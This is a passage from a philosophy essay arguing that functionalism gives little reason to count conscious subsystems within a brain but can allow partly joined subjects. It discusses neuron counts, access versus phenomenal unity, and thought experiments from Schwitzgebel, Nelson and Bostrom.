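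The number of subsystems could matter a great deal in ethics. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If the number of subsystems rose in proportion to the number of neurons, and all of them suffered whenever the whole animal did, a human in pain would contain about 390 times as much pain as a chicken in similar pain. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* argues that physicalism should be rejected because it can hardly avoid the absurd result that many subjects near you have almost the same experiences as you.

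But functionalism gives little support to the premise that parts of a brain would be conscious on their own. A group of neurons doesn't have the right causal role just because it is large. A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, but even if flies are conscious, it doesn't follow that every group of 200,000 neurons in a human brain is too. The fly's brain evolved to find food and avoid danger, whereas a patch of human visual cortex only contributes to what the rest of the brain does. Extra neurons may also make one process more precise without creating further copies of it. And some functions that experience may require, such as selecting what to attend to, probably occur only once or a few times in each brain.

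Defenders of conscious subsystems can ask why only broadcasting to the whole brain should count, since information also spreads within small regions. Functionalists can answer that a small region lacks systems for planning, memory and action, but they may have no exact rule for how many of these a subject needs. So they have good reason to deny that a brain contains hundreds of thousands of hidden subjects, but less reason to insist that it never contains a fraction of a subject in addition to the person.

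### Why functionalists can expect this result

In their 2023 argument, Schwitzgebel and Nelson explicitly assume that functionalism is true and that the connections between processes determine how many minds there are. Since these connections come in degrees, functionalists should expect cases between one mind and several. They can also say which difference in organization matters, namely which processes can use which information.

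These differences affect what a system can do. Schwitzgebel points out in *Unified vs. Partly Disunified Reasoners* (2024) that nobody infers "P and Q" if one person believes only P and another believes only Q. In Overlap, one subject can report a cookie and a bell, and the other a bell and an aeroplane, but neither can report all three. Both also avoid Joe's kind of mistake, because each correctly describes its own experiences. Bostrom's lucky computer is harder for a functionalist to explain, because it gives the same reports as a reliable one but supposedly contains less experience.

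The functionalist's argument still has a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes phenomenal unity from access unity, which experiences have when the same systems can use their contents. The robots and processes directly illustrate only degrees of access unity. Someone who thinks that experience is more than these functions can say that the number of subjects changes sharply while access changes smoothly. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that a tiny extra connection could then turn 201 streams of experience into one while the robots kept saying almost exactly the same things. A functionalist who thinks that having experiences together just is being able to use them together doesn't face this problem.

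Accepting partly joined subjects doesn't commit her to fractional quantities of experience. If the two subjects in Overlap shared a burning pain instead of the sound of a bell, each would have the whole pain, though we might be unsure whether to count it once or twice when deciding how bad it was.
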